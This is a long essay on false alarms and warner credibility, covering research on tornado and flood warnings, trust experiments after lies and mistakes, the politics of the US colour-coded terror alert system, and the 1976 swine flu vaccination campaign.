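People who perceived more false alarms were more likely to have acted, but so were people who rated tornado alerts as more accurate. Some people may pay more attention to alerts, and so remember both accurate alerts and false alarms and act more often. People who took shelter unnecessarily may also remember the false alarm better than those who didn't take shelter. The result therefore gives little reason to think that false alarms cause people to take more care.

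In the same surveys, people said how a false alarm would change their response to the next warning. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, 44% that they would be more critical, and 55% that they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. Looking for more information can be sensible, but it takes time, and by 2004 US tornado warnings gave only about 13 minutes' notice on average. A person who believes the next warning but spends ten minutes checking it may be hardly safer than one who ignores it.

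### Hurricanes, floods and a faulty siren

In 1996 the authorities twice ordered people to leave the coast of South Carolina, for Hurricane Bertha and then for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) examined how South Carolina residents responded to the two orders. According to Barnes's summary, the unnecessary evacuation did not deter people from leaving again. They weighed official orders with many other considerations, including their own circumstances and other sources of weather information, and expected to do the same next time. LeClerc cites an analysis of other hurricanes which found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again, but also cites research in which residents gave past false alarms as a reason for staying.

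Barnes surveyed 419 people living in or beside floodplains in Denver, Colorado. Of these, 77% said that a false alarm or two, or a near miss, would not make them trust later warnings less, and 78% said they would prefer more warnings even if that meant more false alarms. Men and younger people were less tolerant. The answers are about hypothetical warnings and come from the 16.5% of people who returned the questionnaire. Barnes acknowledges that people may not act as they say they would. Asking about only one or two false alarms is also a very mild test of whether people lose trust.

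In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, people believed the siren when it first sounded by mistake in July 2020, and the road out of town filled with cars. After several more false alarms, Nautilus reports, the mayor would drive up to the evacuation site and find that nobody else was coming. Collienne Becker, a resident who had expected to die during the first alarm, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew that waiting was probably the wrong decision. But the director of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left the centre better prepared to evacuate. The nearly empty evacuation site is a very clear sign of the cry-wolf effect, although these are a few people's accounts and not a survey.

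### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured the response. Saying you would shelter from a hypothetical tornado is easier than waking your children at 3 a.m. for a real one. But the gap between what people say and what they do can't explain all of the disagreement. Ripberger and colleagues asked about intentions and found an effect, while Barnes asked about attitudes and found little sign of one. Trainor's and Lim's teams both asked about real behaviour, and their results still differed.

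The official false alarm ratio is also a poor measure of any one person's experience. It is calculated for a whole county, and some residents may have been asleep or out of town during a false alarm. The weather service doesn't tell the public afterwards that a warning was false, so people must judge for themselves. If a tornado touches down 15 miles away, the official record counts the warning as correct, but a resident who saw only rain may remember it as a false alarm.

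The false alarm ratios in the surveys by Lim and colleagues were also based on few warnings. Counties had received an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one more confirmed tornado would have changed a typical county's ratio by about eight percentage points. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. With the ratios so noisy and so many at the maximum, the surveys could easily have missed a real effect. The study by Trainor and colleagues could instead have found an effect that isn't there, because its 804 respondents lived in only 17 places and a few unusual counties could have produced the result. Simmons and Sutter's analysis is less vulnerable to both problems because it covers 19 years of tornadoes across the country. That is a reason to give it more weight, even though it is indirect.

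South Carolina residents watched two hurricanes approach for days and narrowly miss them, striking the next state instead, so they could see that the danger was real and the order reasonable. In Carnation the dam was never in danger, and accidents and faulty equipment set off the alarms. Forecasters would count both cases as false alarms, but only Carnation's gave people a good reason to doubt the next one. Most of the interviews by Trainor and colleagues took place after a real tornado nearby, which may be why so few respondents thought false alarms were common.

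Whether people respond also depends on how burdensome responding is. A rise in the false alarm ratio from 75% to 87% cuts the chance that a tornado warning is correct from 25% to 13%. Under the cost-loss rule, someone who finds it worthwhile to shelter at any chance above 5% should do so in both cases. If most people have thresholds that low, a study could find no change in behaviour even though everyone had noticed the false alarms and correctly concluded that the warnings were less reliable. Evacuating for a hurricane is far more burdensome, and people in South Carolina were still willing to do it twice. But they had days to follow the storm and make up their own minds, which nobody has with a tornado or a burst dam.

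Reviewers have not settled the question. Trainor and colleagues judged that much of the earlier research on hazards had found no cry-wolf effect, while *False Alarms and Near Misses* states that warnings for hazards with a high false alarm ratio become less effective at prompting early action over time. Honest false alarms probably do reduce people's response somewhat. The effect is likely largest where nearly every alarm has been false, where people could see no sign of danger, and where responding is expensive. An occasional false alarm from an otherwise trusted source seems to do little harm.

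### What weather warnings cannot show

A weather service gains very little from a tornado warning. It doesn't sell shelters, and it can't use the warning to make anyone sign a contract. Its forecasters' one bias is that they tend to warn too often, because people blame them more for a missed storm than for a false alarm. But the Denver survey suggests that most of the public also prefers false alarms to missed storms, so this bias gives listeners little reason to feel used.

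In the previous section's worked example, a false alarm reduced belief in later warnings mostly by making the listener suspect that the warner was self-interested. People hardly suspect a weather service of that. Suppose the listener starts out 99.9% sure that the warner is honest, and the other numbers stay the same. The first alarm raises belief in the danger to 48%. If it proves false, the listener is still 99% sure that the warner is honest, and the next alarm raises belief to 47%. In the earlier example, where the listener started out only 80% sure, the first alarm raised belief to 25% and the next raised it to only 11%. So even if researchers proved that false tornado warnings had no effect on anyone, a false alarm from a company or politician with something to gain could still seriously weaken belief in the next warning.

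Of these studies, Trainor and colleagues came closest to examining motive when they asked people what a false alarm is. The 35% who defined it as a warning without good cause, including the few who mentioned lies, were neither more nor less likely than others to have taken protective action. That is mildly reassuring, but the question was about false alarms in general. Someone who defines a false alarm as an unjustified warning may still think their own weather service has never issued one.

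People also get a lot of practice judging weather warnings. They can usually see within an hour or so whether a tornado came, and in some counties this happens several times a year. After ten warnings, they have a fair idea of how much to trust the eleventh. When a warning is about a catastrophe that has never happened, they can judge it only by their opinion of the warner, which would suffer if they suspected an ulterior motive.

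People may also feel differently about an honest false alarm than about one used as leverage. Lim and colleagues asked people how they feel during a tornado warning and how they feel when no tornado comes. Relief and gratitude rose sharply after a false alarm, while anger did not change. Relief is a natural response to an honest mistake that turned out well. Nobody in these studies had to consider how they would feel if they learned that the forecaster had wanted something from them.

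## Does it matter whether a false alarm was a mistake or a tactic?

In theory, whether a false alarm was a mistake or a tactic matters a great deal, provided listeners can find out which it was. The earlier listener was 80% sure that a warner was honest, but only 29% sure after one false alarm. Suppose an inquiry establishes why the alarm was false. Assume that honest and self-interested warners both make honest mistakes on 5% of occasions when there is no danger, and that self-interested warners invent a danger on another 45%.

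| What the listener learns about the false alarm | Confidence that the warner is honest | Belief in the danger after the next alarm |
|---|---|---|
| It was an honest mistake | 80% | 25% |
| Nothing | 29% | 11% |
| It was a tactic | 0% | 9% |

Proof that a false alarm was a mistake doesn't make the warner seem less honest here, because honest and dishonest warners make mistakes equally often, though in practice it would make the listener doubt the warner's competence. If the listener doesn't know the reason for the false alarm, the warner loses nearly as much trust as if it were proven to be a tactic. An inquiry could therefore help an honest warner a lot and would do a dishonest one little further harm.

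### What a lie adds to bad behaviour

In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. In each round, the player could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. If passed, it tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner's moves followed a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Players saw what the partner would have done even when they kept their money.

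Half the players also received a handwritten note before each of the first two rounds, falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, some players in each half received a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, or both.

The lies worked at first. Among players who got no later message, those who had received false notes were 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money in round 2. By round 3 both groups were equally wary. Then the partner began to play fair, and players who had seen selfish play but no lies recovered their trust much faster. By round 6 they were 36 percentage points more likely to pass their money than those who had also been lied to.

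The new promise raised passing in round 3 by 58 points among players who had heard no lies, but by only about 7 points among those who had. The apology made no significant difference to either group.

Schweitzer and his co-authors conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, but a seven-round game is too short to establish that. By round 6 the players had seen only three fair returns. The estimated permanent gap of 37 points comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the rounds played, and its standard error is 17 points.

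A real partner who lied in this way would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, averaged over all the later messages, compared with $8.53 without the lies. In the next four rounds the liar would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48. Over all six rounds the liar would have earned about $3 less in total. Someone who needed only one big win would still have done better by lying, as Sobel's model of reputation predicts.

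The experiment did not include honest mistakes, since every player's partner took the money on purpose. A mistake would presumably have done less damage than open greed, so the difference between a mistake and a lie is probably larger than the one Schweitzer and his co-authors measured.

### Ignorance and dishonesty

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared mistakes with deliberate wrongdoing. They filmed a job interview in which a recruiter tells an accountant that people at her last firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version, her accusers said she didn't know the tax rules. In the other, they said she did it deliberately.

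In a pilot study, 71 students rated the job candidate just before and just after the accusation, mostly on seven-point scales. When she was accused of ignorance, their rating of her integrity fell from 5.3 to 3.5 and their willingness to hire her from 5.3 to 3.3. When she was accused of dishonesty, the same ratings fell from 5.1 to 2.1 and from 4.8 to 2.0. But their willingness to put themselves at risk by relying on her, a more general measure, fell by about 1.5 points in both cases.

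The recruiter had only hearsay, but that was enough to do this damage. A sincere warner could presumably lose trust the same way if someone merely alleged an ulterior motive.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how people judge character. Even competent people sometimes fail, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence. But people believe that only dishonest people act dishonestly, so a single dishonest act seems to prove that someone is dishonest. In the table above, confidence falls to zero after a proven tactic because of the same assumption.

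In the main experiments, the accountant either apologised or denied the accusation. With 200 students and no verdict on her guilt, an apology worked better for ignorance and a denial worked better for dishonesty. Among students who saw the version with the accusation of dishonesty, the average rating of her integrity was 4.4 after a denial and 2.7 after an apology. Another 444 students also read an official-looking memo with the result of an investigation. These are the ratings from those who learned that she was guilty:

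| Accusation and response | Her integrity | Willingness to hire her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apologised | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Ignorance, denied it | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Dishonesty, apologised | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Dishonesty, denied it | 2.7 | 2.8 |

After an apology, students rated the dishonest accountant's integrity far lower than the ignorant one's, but were almost as willing to hire her. They may have valued her skill, since they rated her much more competent. The memo may also have blurred the distinction between dishonesty and ignorance, because both versions accused the accountant of "malfeasance". The result is still a reason not to infer people's behaviour from the trust they report. It may not apply to warnings, however, because a listener who can't check a warning needs the warner to be honest above all.

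The experiments also suggest that people accused of using an alarm as a tactic will usually deny it. A denial protects them unless someone finds proof, and proof of motive is rare. Someone who gave the warning honestly would deny it too, so a denial doesn't help listeners much in telling the two apart.

### Speaking for and against one's interest

Listeners also take a speaker's interests into account before anyone has caught the speaker doing anything wrong. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken published the same year. People read about a small town whose main industry could clean up its waste either quickly, at some financial risk, or gradually, at the risk of permanently polluting the river. A lawyer running for mayor argued for the environmental side.

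Some people learned that the lawyer had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. People who heard the expected argument from the environmentalist thought he was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts. Other people learned who was in the audience, and they thought the lawyer was insincere if his speech suited that audience. In both cases he was less persuasive than when his speech went against his background or his audience.

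The sincere but one-sided speaker resembles someone who raises a false alarm by mistake, and the speaker who flatters the audience resembles someone who raises one as a tactic. Listeners discounted both speakers, so people can distrust a warning even when the person giving it believes it.

Even a disreputable person can be convincing when speaking against their own interest. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), mentioned in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a manufacturer's warning about its own product raised belief more than an honest expert's warning did.

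These comparisons do not show whether listeners penalise self-interest or reward its absence. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that included speakers about whom listeners had no expectations. Speakers who said what their interests would predict were slightly less credible than these speakers, but just as persuasive. If that is typical, someone with an obvious interest in giving a warning may be no less persuasive than a stranger. Wood also notes that other experiments did not always find the predicted effects.

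Research on climate scientists gives another reason to doubt that people always trust a speaker less for showing an agenda. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Vraga and colleagues showed each of their American participants one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from information to support for particular policies. According to *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (2017), by the blogger dana1981, the scientist's credibility fell only after a call to build more nuclear power plants, and not after a general call for a strong effort against climate change or the other policy statements.

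People probably objected to nuclear power rather than to the scientist's motives. If they distrusted advocacy itself, the other policy statements should also have hurt the scientist. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but cautioned in a commentary that they were not "a green light" to speak without considering the consequences.

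The study is only indirect evidence about alarms raised for gain, because the scientist wanted a policy but had no contract to win or product to sell. People may resent a warner who wants their money even if they forgive one who wants the danger dealt with.

### When the warner admits an interest

Having warners declare what they stand to gain is an obvious remedy that can backfire, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People who knew about an adviser's conflict of interest still did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers felt they had given fair warning and were free to exaggerate, and because exaggerating could offset the discount they expected. The second reason is the spiral Crawford and Sobel described, in which a speaker exaggerates more when the listener corrects for exaggeration.

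For example, suppose the true chance of a computer failure is 5%. A consultant who doesn't disclose a commission says 10%, and the customer believes it. If the consultant instead discloses the commission but says 20%, the more sceptical customer takes off a quarter and believes 15%, which is further from the truth.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always backfire. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experiments disagree, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and social norms can reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A warner with a stake in an alarm may sincerely believe it, in which case the listener has no obvious lie to discount.

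If people usually put too much trust in advice from those who stand to gain from it, they may keep believing warners who use alarms for gain longer than they should. That would weaken the cry-wolf effect, but only because people would be acting on more bad warnings.

### From motive to falsehood

A person's motive for giving a warning is evidence about how often they would raise the alarm if nothing were wrong, and so about how much weight to give the alarm. It isn't evidence about whether the danger exists, so people are mistaken when they argue, as they often do, that a warning must be false because someone gains from it.

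In the earlier worked example, a listener who hears an alarm from a warner they believe is honest puts the probability of danger at 49%. Learning that the warner is self-interested cuts this to 9%, still slightly above the 5% they started with. Discounting a warning can undo the increase it caused, but it can't by itself lower the listener's estimate below its starting point.

Critics go too far when they treat a motive for giving a warning as proof that the warning is false. If a company had learned in 1998 that its Y2K consultant was on commission, it would have had good reason to get a second opinion, but it would have known no more about whether its computers would fail. Likewise, the charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing is a reason to look for other evidence, but not to think AI is safe. Critics should also discount reassurance from anyone who would lose money if people were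 worried.

The motive behind a warning matters when listeners can't check the argument for themselves, so defenders go too far when they reply that only the argument counts. If a consultant points to a line of code that will fail in 2000, and the customer's own programmer agrees, the consultant's fee doesn't matter. But most people can't check what an AI model did inside a company's laboratory. They have only the company's word, and how much they should trust it depends on whether the company would have said the same thing if it were false.

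A warner who sincerely believes the danger is real may still be biased, so defenders who point to that sincerity answer only an accusation of lying. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to work on it, and people whose jobs depend on a danger may find it easier to believe in. Either way, they will sometimes raise the alarm when a neutral person would not.

A correct warning doesn't prove that the person who gave it was honest, since a self-interested person may catch real dangers as often as an honest one. The Y2K consultants who found the fault on BP's oil platforms were right, but we can't tell from that what they would have told a customer whose systems had no faults.

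A warner's self-interest can make the danger less likely to be real if the warner could easily have proved it and didn't. Someone so eager to be believed would probably have shown the proof if it existed. Suppose that when the danger is real, a self-interested warner publishes proof 60% of the time, raises the alarm without proof 30% of the time, and stays quiet 10% of the time. When there is no danger, the warner has no proof to publish but still raises the alarm 50% of the time. An alarm without proof should then lower a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to about 3%.

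That inference is weaker if the warner has a good reason for secrecy. For example, a company that finds a way for its AI model to break into power stations should not publish the instructions. But a company that has found nothing can give the same reason for withholding details, and outsiders may be unable to tell the two companies apart.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have warned people of a catastrophe and varied what the warner stood to gain. The experiment using a speech about the polluted river comes fairly close, because the speech concerned lasting harm and the experiment varied the speaker's interests. But it used one speech about one town, and listeners did not hear a second warning after the first proved false. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues studied how people judged a scientist's motives on topics that included flu and severe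 weather. They varied the solution the scientist proposed, not what the scientist stood to gain.

The evidence that a tactical false alarm does more damage than a mistaken one comes mainly from a game played for a few dollars and a story about a fictional accountant. This is reasonable evidence that people treat lies and errors differently, but it shows little about how large the difference would be for a warning that could save their lives.

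Researchers could study the effect of a suspected motive quite cheaply by adapting LeClerc and Joslyn's game about salting icy roads. They could tell half the players that the advice came from a company that sells salt, and the other half that it came from a weather service. If both groups saw the same forecasts and false alarms, any difference in how often they salted the roads would be due to the suspected motive.

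## Did the colour-coded terror alerts lose the public's belief?

By 2009 the US government's advisers had concluded that the public had little confidence in the colour-coded terror alerts. But people kept reacting to the alerts for longer than one would expect from the many jokes about them. Suspicion of political motives is only one of several plausible reasons for the decline in confidence.

The alerts are a better test than weather warnings of what happens when the person giving a warning may gain from it. Security was the president's strongest issue, so reminding voters about terrorism might have helped him.

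### How the system worked

Tom Ridge, then head of the White House Office of Homeland Security, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. People had complained that the warnings officials issued the previous autumn were too general. The new system had five levels of risk: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe).

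At first, the attorney general set the alert level. In February 2003 the job passed to the secretary of homeland security, by then Ridge, who normally consulted a council of senior officials. If they could not agree, the president decided, according to *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit by what is now the Government Accountability Office. The government never published criteria for each colour. A level was meant to reflect both how likely an attack was and how much harm it might do, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely large one.

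When the alert colour changed, civilian federal agencies had to adjust their security, for example by having guards patrol more often. States, cities and companies could decide for themselves whether and how to respond. In *Color Bind* (2007), the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen report that the system's designers expected agencies and local officials to spend a year planning their response to each alert level, but that both turned to more urgent work and never made those plans.

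The level started at yellow and rose to orange nationwide five times, all between September 2002 and January 2004, for about three months in total. Three later orange alerts each covered a single industry: finance in August 2004, public transport in July 2005 and airlines in August 2006. The level reached red once, for flights from Britain, after British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners. It never fell to blue or green. In November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines, which had been at orange for more than four years.

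None of the orange alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell, according to Shapiro and Cohen. Only the August 2004 alert was publicly linked to later arrests, in London, and there is no evidence that it led to them. The alerts must have looked like false alarms to most people. Some may have worked, since terrorists who see extra guards can postpone an attack or choose another target, but outsiders could not tell whether they had, as with the Y2K repairs.

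### The charge of political use

In February 2003, officials changed the alert level for reasons other than the threat, in the first publicised case of this kind. With war in Iraq imminent, the administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could raise it again when the fighting started. An anonymous official explained that raising it to red would shut public buildings and could cause panic. Avoiding panic was a respectable aim with no obvious electoral benefit, but anyone who relaxed when the level fell to yellow was relying on a change that was not based on the threat.

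The charge that the alerts were a campaign tool became prominent in 2004. On August 1, three days after the end of the Democratic convention that nominated John Kerry to run against President George W. Bush, Ridge raised the level to orange for financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington. The warning named buildings and mentioned car and truck bombs, so it was far more specific than earlier national alerts. The same day Howard Dean, who had lost the Democratic nomination to Kerry, complained on CNN that Bush used terrorism as a "trump card" whenever he had bad news, and that nobody could know how much of the alert was real.

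Officials soon acknowledged that some of the intelligence was several years old. Its age made people ask why the government had raised the alarm that week, although old intelligence can still point to an active plot. In a Fox News poll on August 3 and 4, 40% of respondents thought increases in the alert level were wholly or partly political. The orange alert lasted until November 10, eight days after Bush won the election. The system had no clear procedure for lowering the level, so one would expect alerts to last a long time even without a political motive, though the timing looks suspicious.

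Ridge added to the suspicion in his 2009 memoir, *The Test of Our Times*. He wrote that senior officials, including Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Attorney General John Ashcroft, had pressed him to raise the level just before the election, and that he had refused. There was a possible security reason for the request, since a new video of Osama bin Laden had appeared four days before the vote. Rumsfeld's spokesman dismissed the story, and Frances Townsend, Bush's former homeland security adviser, denied that politics played any part. Ridge then said he was not second-guessing his colleagues.

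Both sides agreed that officials had discussed raising the alert level, but they disagreed about why some officials wanted to. Ridge had inferred a motive and had a book to sell, while the people he accused had reputations to protect. The level stayed the same, so if Ridge's account is right, officials tried to use an alert for political gain and failed.

Shapiro and Cohen also see tacit confirmation of political pressure in Ridge's 2005 remark that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level when he saw little reason to. They probably read too much into it. In the same remarks, Ridge said he had sometimes disagreed with the intelligence assessment, and had sometimes accepted it but thought it did not justify putting the country on alert. Officials can disagree about both for reasons unrelated to elections.

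### Did the alerts help Bush?

The best-known evidence that Bush gained from the alerts is a 2004 study by Robb Willer, then a sociology graduate student at Cornell. Willer compared terror warnings reported in The Washington Post from February 2001 to May 2004 with Gallup polls on the president, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004). Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the week after a warning, The New York Sun's *Election Desk* reported. Approval of how he handled the economy also rose. Terror warnings contain no economic news, so people were probably rallying to the president in general.

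Warnings often coincided with other events that could have affected the polls. The first orange alert covered the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, and the third began with the invasion of Iraq. Accounts differ on what Willer controlled for. Shapiro and Cohen say he controlled for the economy and for other events that usually affect approval. In a press report quoted by the blog Southerly Buster (2004), Willer said he had controlled for the wars and the capture of Saddam Hussein, though not for good economic news.

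Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, found instead that orange alerts generally made people more concerned about another attack but had no effect on approval of Bush. They used two national surveys and a series of surveys in Michigan, carried out between late 2001 and June 2004. Soon after September 11, people who worried more about terrorism were more likely to approve of Bush, but by the spring of 2004 they were less likely to.

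The two results may be compatible. Each Michigan survey covered up to 1,000 people over four to six weeks, or about 200 a week. The margin of error for a weekly sample that small is about seven points either way, so a one-week rise of 2.75 points could easily go unnoticed. The effect may also have faded. Brian Silver told The State News (2004), Michigan State University's student newspaper, that a higher alert level had helped Bush shortly after the attacks but no longer did. Willer's average could combine a large early gain with little or no gain later.

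Even if an alert clearly helped Bush, that would not prove that anyone issued it for that purpose. Officials might also have issued an alert expecting a gain that never came. Commentators in 2004 widely assumed that any talk of terrorism helped Bush, and Davis and Silver set out to test that assumption.

Their finding about concern is better evidence of whether people still believed the alerts. *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States* (Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro, 2007) compared opinion polls with 373 television news reports broadcast between October 2001 and the end of 2004, and found something similar. Official alerts significantly affected how threatened Americans felt, as did messages from al-Qaeda's leaders. If everyone had dismissed the alerts as a campaign trick, they should have had little effect on people's fears. But this is an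 average effect, so the 40% who suspected politics may have been unmoved while others worried more.

### What people and local officials did

In March 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current alert level. In polls from around that time, 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routines because of an alert.

That 9% is weak evidence of disbelief, because officials seldom asked people to do more. During the orange alert over the 2003 holidays, they told people to carry on with their visits and trips. Kenneth Allen, who ran the advocacy group Partnership for Public Warning, told Congress that this advice made the alert less credible, since a serious threat should require some change in behaviour. A 2009 study in the American Journal of Public Health found that several groups, including disabled people and some ethnic minorities, were more likely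 than others to think the alert level was higher than it was, and to worry and change their behaviour as a result.

State and local governments had more to do, and GAO asked them about it. It sent questionnaires to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories about three national orange alerts, and received answers from 26 agencies and 43 states and territories. Many had first heard of a change in the level from the news media. Most also said they had not received enough information to know what to protect. This is how many of the 42 states and territories that followed the system received each kind of detail:

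| Information received with the alert | March 2003 | May 2003 | December 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which region or industry was under threat | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| Which site or event was under threat | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| When an attack might come | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| How to prevent an attack | 20 | 18 | 23 |

Of the 40 states that described their response to the December alert, 16 mostly strengthened existing security, 6 mostly added new measures, 13 did a mixture of the two, and 5 mostly left things as they were. GAO found a similar pattern for the two earlier alerts. There is no clear sign that states stopped responding over these nine months, or that the extra detail in December made them do more. But GAO recorded only what kind of measures states took, not how much effort they put in.

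Some agencies and states used "code-orange alert fatigue" to mean that keeping up orange-level security for more than a few days exhausted their staff and budgets, not that repeated alerts had made people stop believing them. Of 15 federal agencies that reported extra spending in both March and December, 11 spent less per day in December. Five of those said their normal security had improved, so they had less to add.

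Shapiro and Cohen give examples of a real decline in responses to the alerts. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert, in September 2002, but did nothing so unusual for later ones. Utah raised its own alert level for the first orange alert, then kept it at yellow for later ones. Shapiro and Cohen conclude that by late 2004 law enforcement all but ignored the system. They rely partly on anonymous interviews and a handful of cases, so it is hard to know how typical Phoenix and Utah were.

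In 2009 Janet Napolitano, President Barack Obama's homeland security secretary, asked a task force to review the system. Its chairs were William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, and Townsend, who had denied Ridge's story the month before. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the task force found that the system worked reasonably well for police and other emergency services but did a poor job of giving the public credible information. Members split evenly on whether to keep the colours. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) quotes their report as describing indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst.

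This was the judgement of a group of officials and experts after 60 days' work, not a measurement of public belief. Indifference is also different from distrust, since people may ignore an honest warning if it never tells them anything useful. The favourable verdict on the emergency services seems to contradict Shapiro and Cohen, but both may be right if police acted on the more detailed advisories they received privately and ignored the colour.

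### Why the system failed

Suspicion of political motives cannot explain the whole decline, because Phoenix had cut back its response by July 2003, more than a year before the alert that followed the Democratic convention. Lowering the alert level in February 2003 may already have harmed trust, but Utah said it held back because it lacked specific information.

The system could also damage its credibility when no election was involved. In September 2003 the department decided to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. In July 2005, after bombings in London, it declared an orange alert for public transport, although Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, said there was no specific, credible information about such an attack. A month later he lowered the level because there was no specific threat. Australia, which also had public alert levels,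 left its level unchanged after the same bombings.

Vague warnings would have been a serious problem even for a government that everyone trusted. Shapiro and Cohen show this with a simple formula. If an attack could hit any of N sites and all are equally likely, then

chance that a given site is hit = chance of an attack after the alert / N

Suppose that a trusted national alert convinces people that the chance of an attack is 50%, and that there are 1,000 possible targets. Each site faces a risk of 0.05%, which is too low to justify much spending on guards. Now suppose that the alert names five buildings, but people suspect it is politically motivated and put the chance of an attack at only 25%. Each building faces a risk of 5%, a hundred times higher. The numbers are invented, but they show how a distrusted warning that names a few targets can give their owners more reason to act than a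 trusted warning to the whole country.

People did pay attention when they had specific information. After the red alert for flights from Britain in August 2006, New York City's main newspapers concentrated on the plot and the new rules for hand luggage. Over five days they ran 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert", and only six mentioned the colours. Schneier (2009) argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* that an alert is ineffective if it creates vague dread and gives people nothing to do. Australia's system drew similar complaints that it was too general and made people anxious. But GAO's results are a reason for caution, since states received much more detail in December 2003 and did not respond very differently.

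Shapiro and Cohen would rather get people to act through trust than through detailed warnings. A detailed warning can expose intelligence sources, and people it doesn't name may relax just as terrorists look for an easier target. These are good reasons to want a trusted warner, but they don't show that lost trust ruined the system.

Alert levels that never came down probably did some harm too. Columbus, Georgia, made protesters pass through metal detectors in November 2002 and later cited the yellow alert as a justification. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2004, noting that the country had been at yellow or above for more than two and a half years, so yellow was hardly exceptional. By 2009 even a member of the government's advisory council was unsure what the level was in New York and Washington.

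However, it may have mattered less than critics thought that the alerts never dropped to green or blue. If yellow is the lowest level people ever see, sensible people will treat it as the all-clear, whatever its official name. The orange alert for airlines was worse because it lasted more than four years, and in that time passengers had no all-clear to compare it with.

Local governments also had to pay for much of the response. A survey by the US Conference of Mayors put the extra cost to cities at $69.5 million a week in March 2003, but only 12% of its members replied and nobody checked their figures. One state estimated its costs for that alert at $3.7 million but could document only about $1.3 million. The national alerts were confusing and expensive for rural areas, which had no obvious targets. Under the cost-loss rule, a small town could believe every alert and still decide that police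 overtime wasn't worth the money. Cost therefore helps explain why local governments cut back, but not why the public lost confidence, since the alerts required very little of most people.

Vagueness is the best-supported explanation, because it applies to both audiences, it was there from the start, and officials gave it as a reason for doing less. It is unclear how much suspicion of political motives added, because the published poll figures do not show whether the 40% who held that suspicion reacted less to the next alert than other respondents did, or whether they distrusted Bush before the alerts began.

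In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with a system of specific alerts with end dates. Grossman (2015) noted in *The Problem of Warning* that the new system had issued no alerts in its first four years, so the public had not yet had any to believe or disbelieve.

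## What happened when public health warnings served other purposes?

Trust in US health agencies fell steeply between 2019 and 2026, but nobody has shown how much of the fall, if any, came from officials using health warnings for other purposes. The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from France, where seasonal flu vaccination fell after a dispute over the 2009 flu pandemic, though that drop may have other explanations.

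Health warnings are easier to study than terror alerts in one way, because vaccination figures show how many people did what the authorities asked. Five American and international cases range from an honest mistake to an order that officials may have issued for reasons unrelated to health. None was as complete a deception as the CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan.

### An honest false alarm in 1976

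In January and February 1976, a new flu virus infected about 200 young men at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Krause (2006) recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that scientists thought it was a direct descendant of the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. Krause had just become director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases when the outbreak occurred. The illness was mostly mild, with one or two deaths. But the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had noted that flu pandemics came about every 11 years, and the last had been in 1968.

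President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 45 million people received the vaccine. The virus never appeared outside Fort Dix. The authorities suspended the campaign after ten weeks because early figures suggested that vaccinated people were about seven times as likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases in all.

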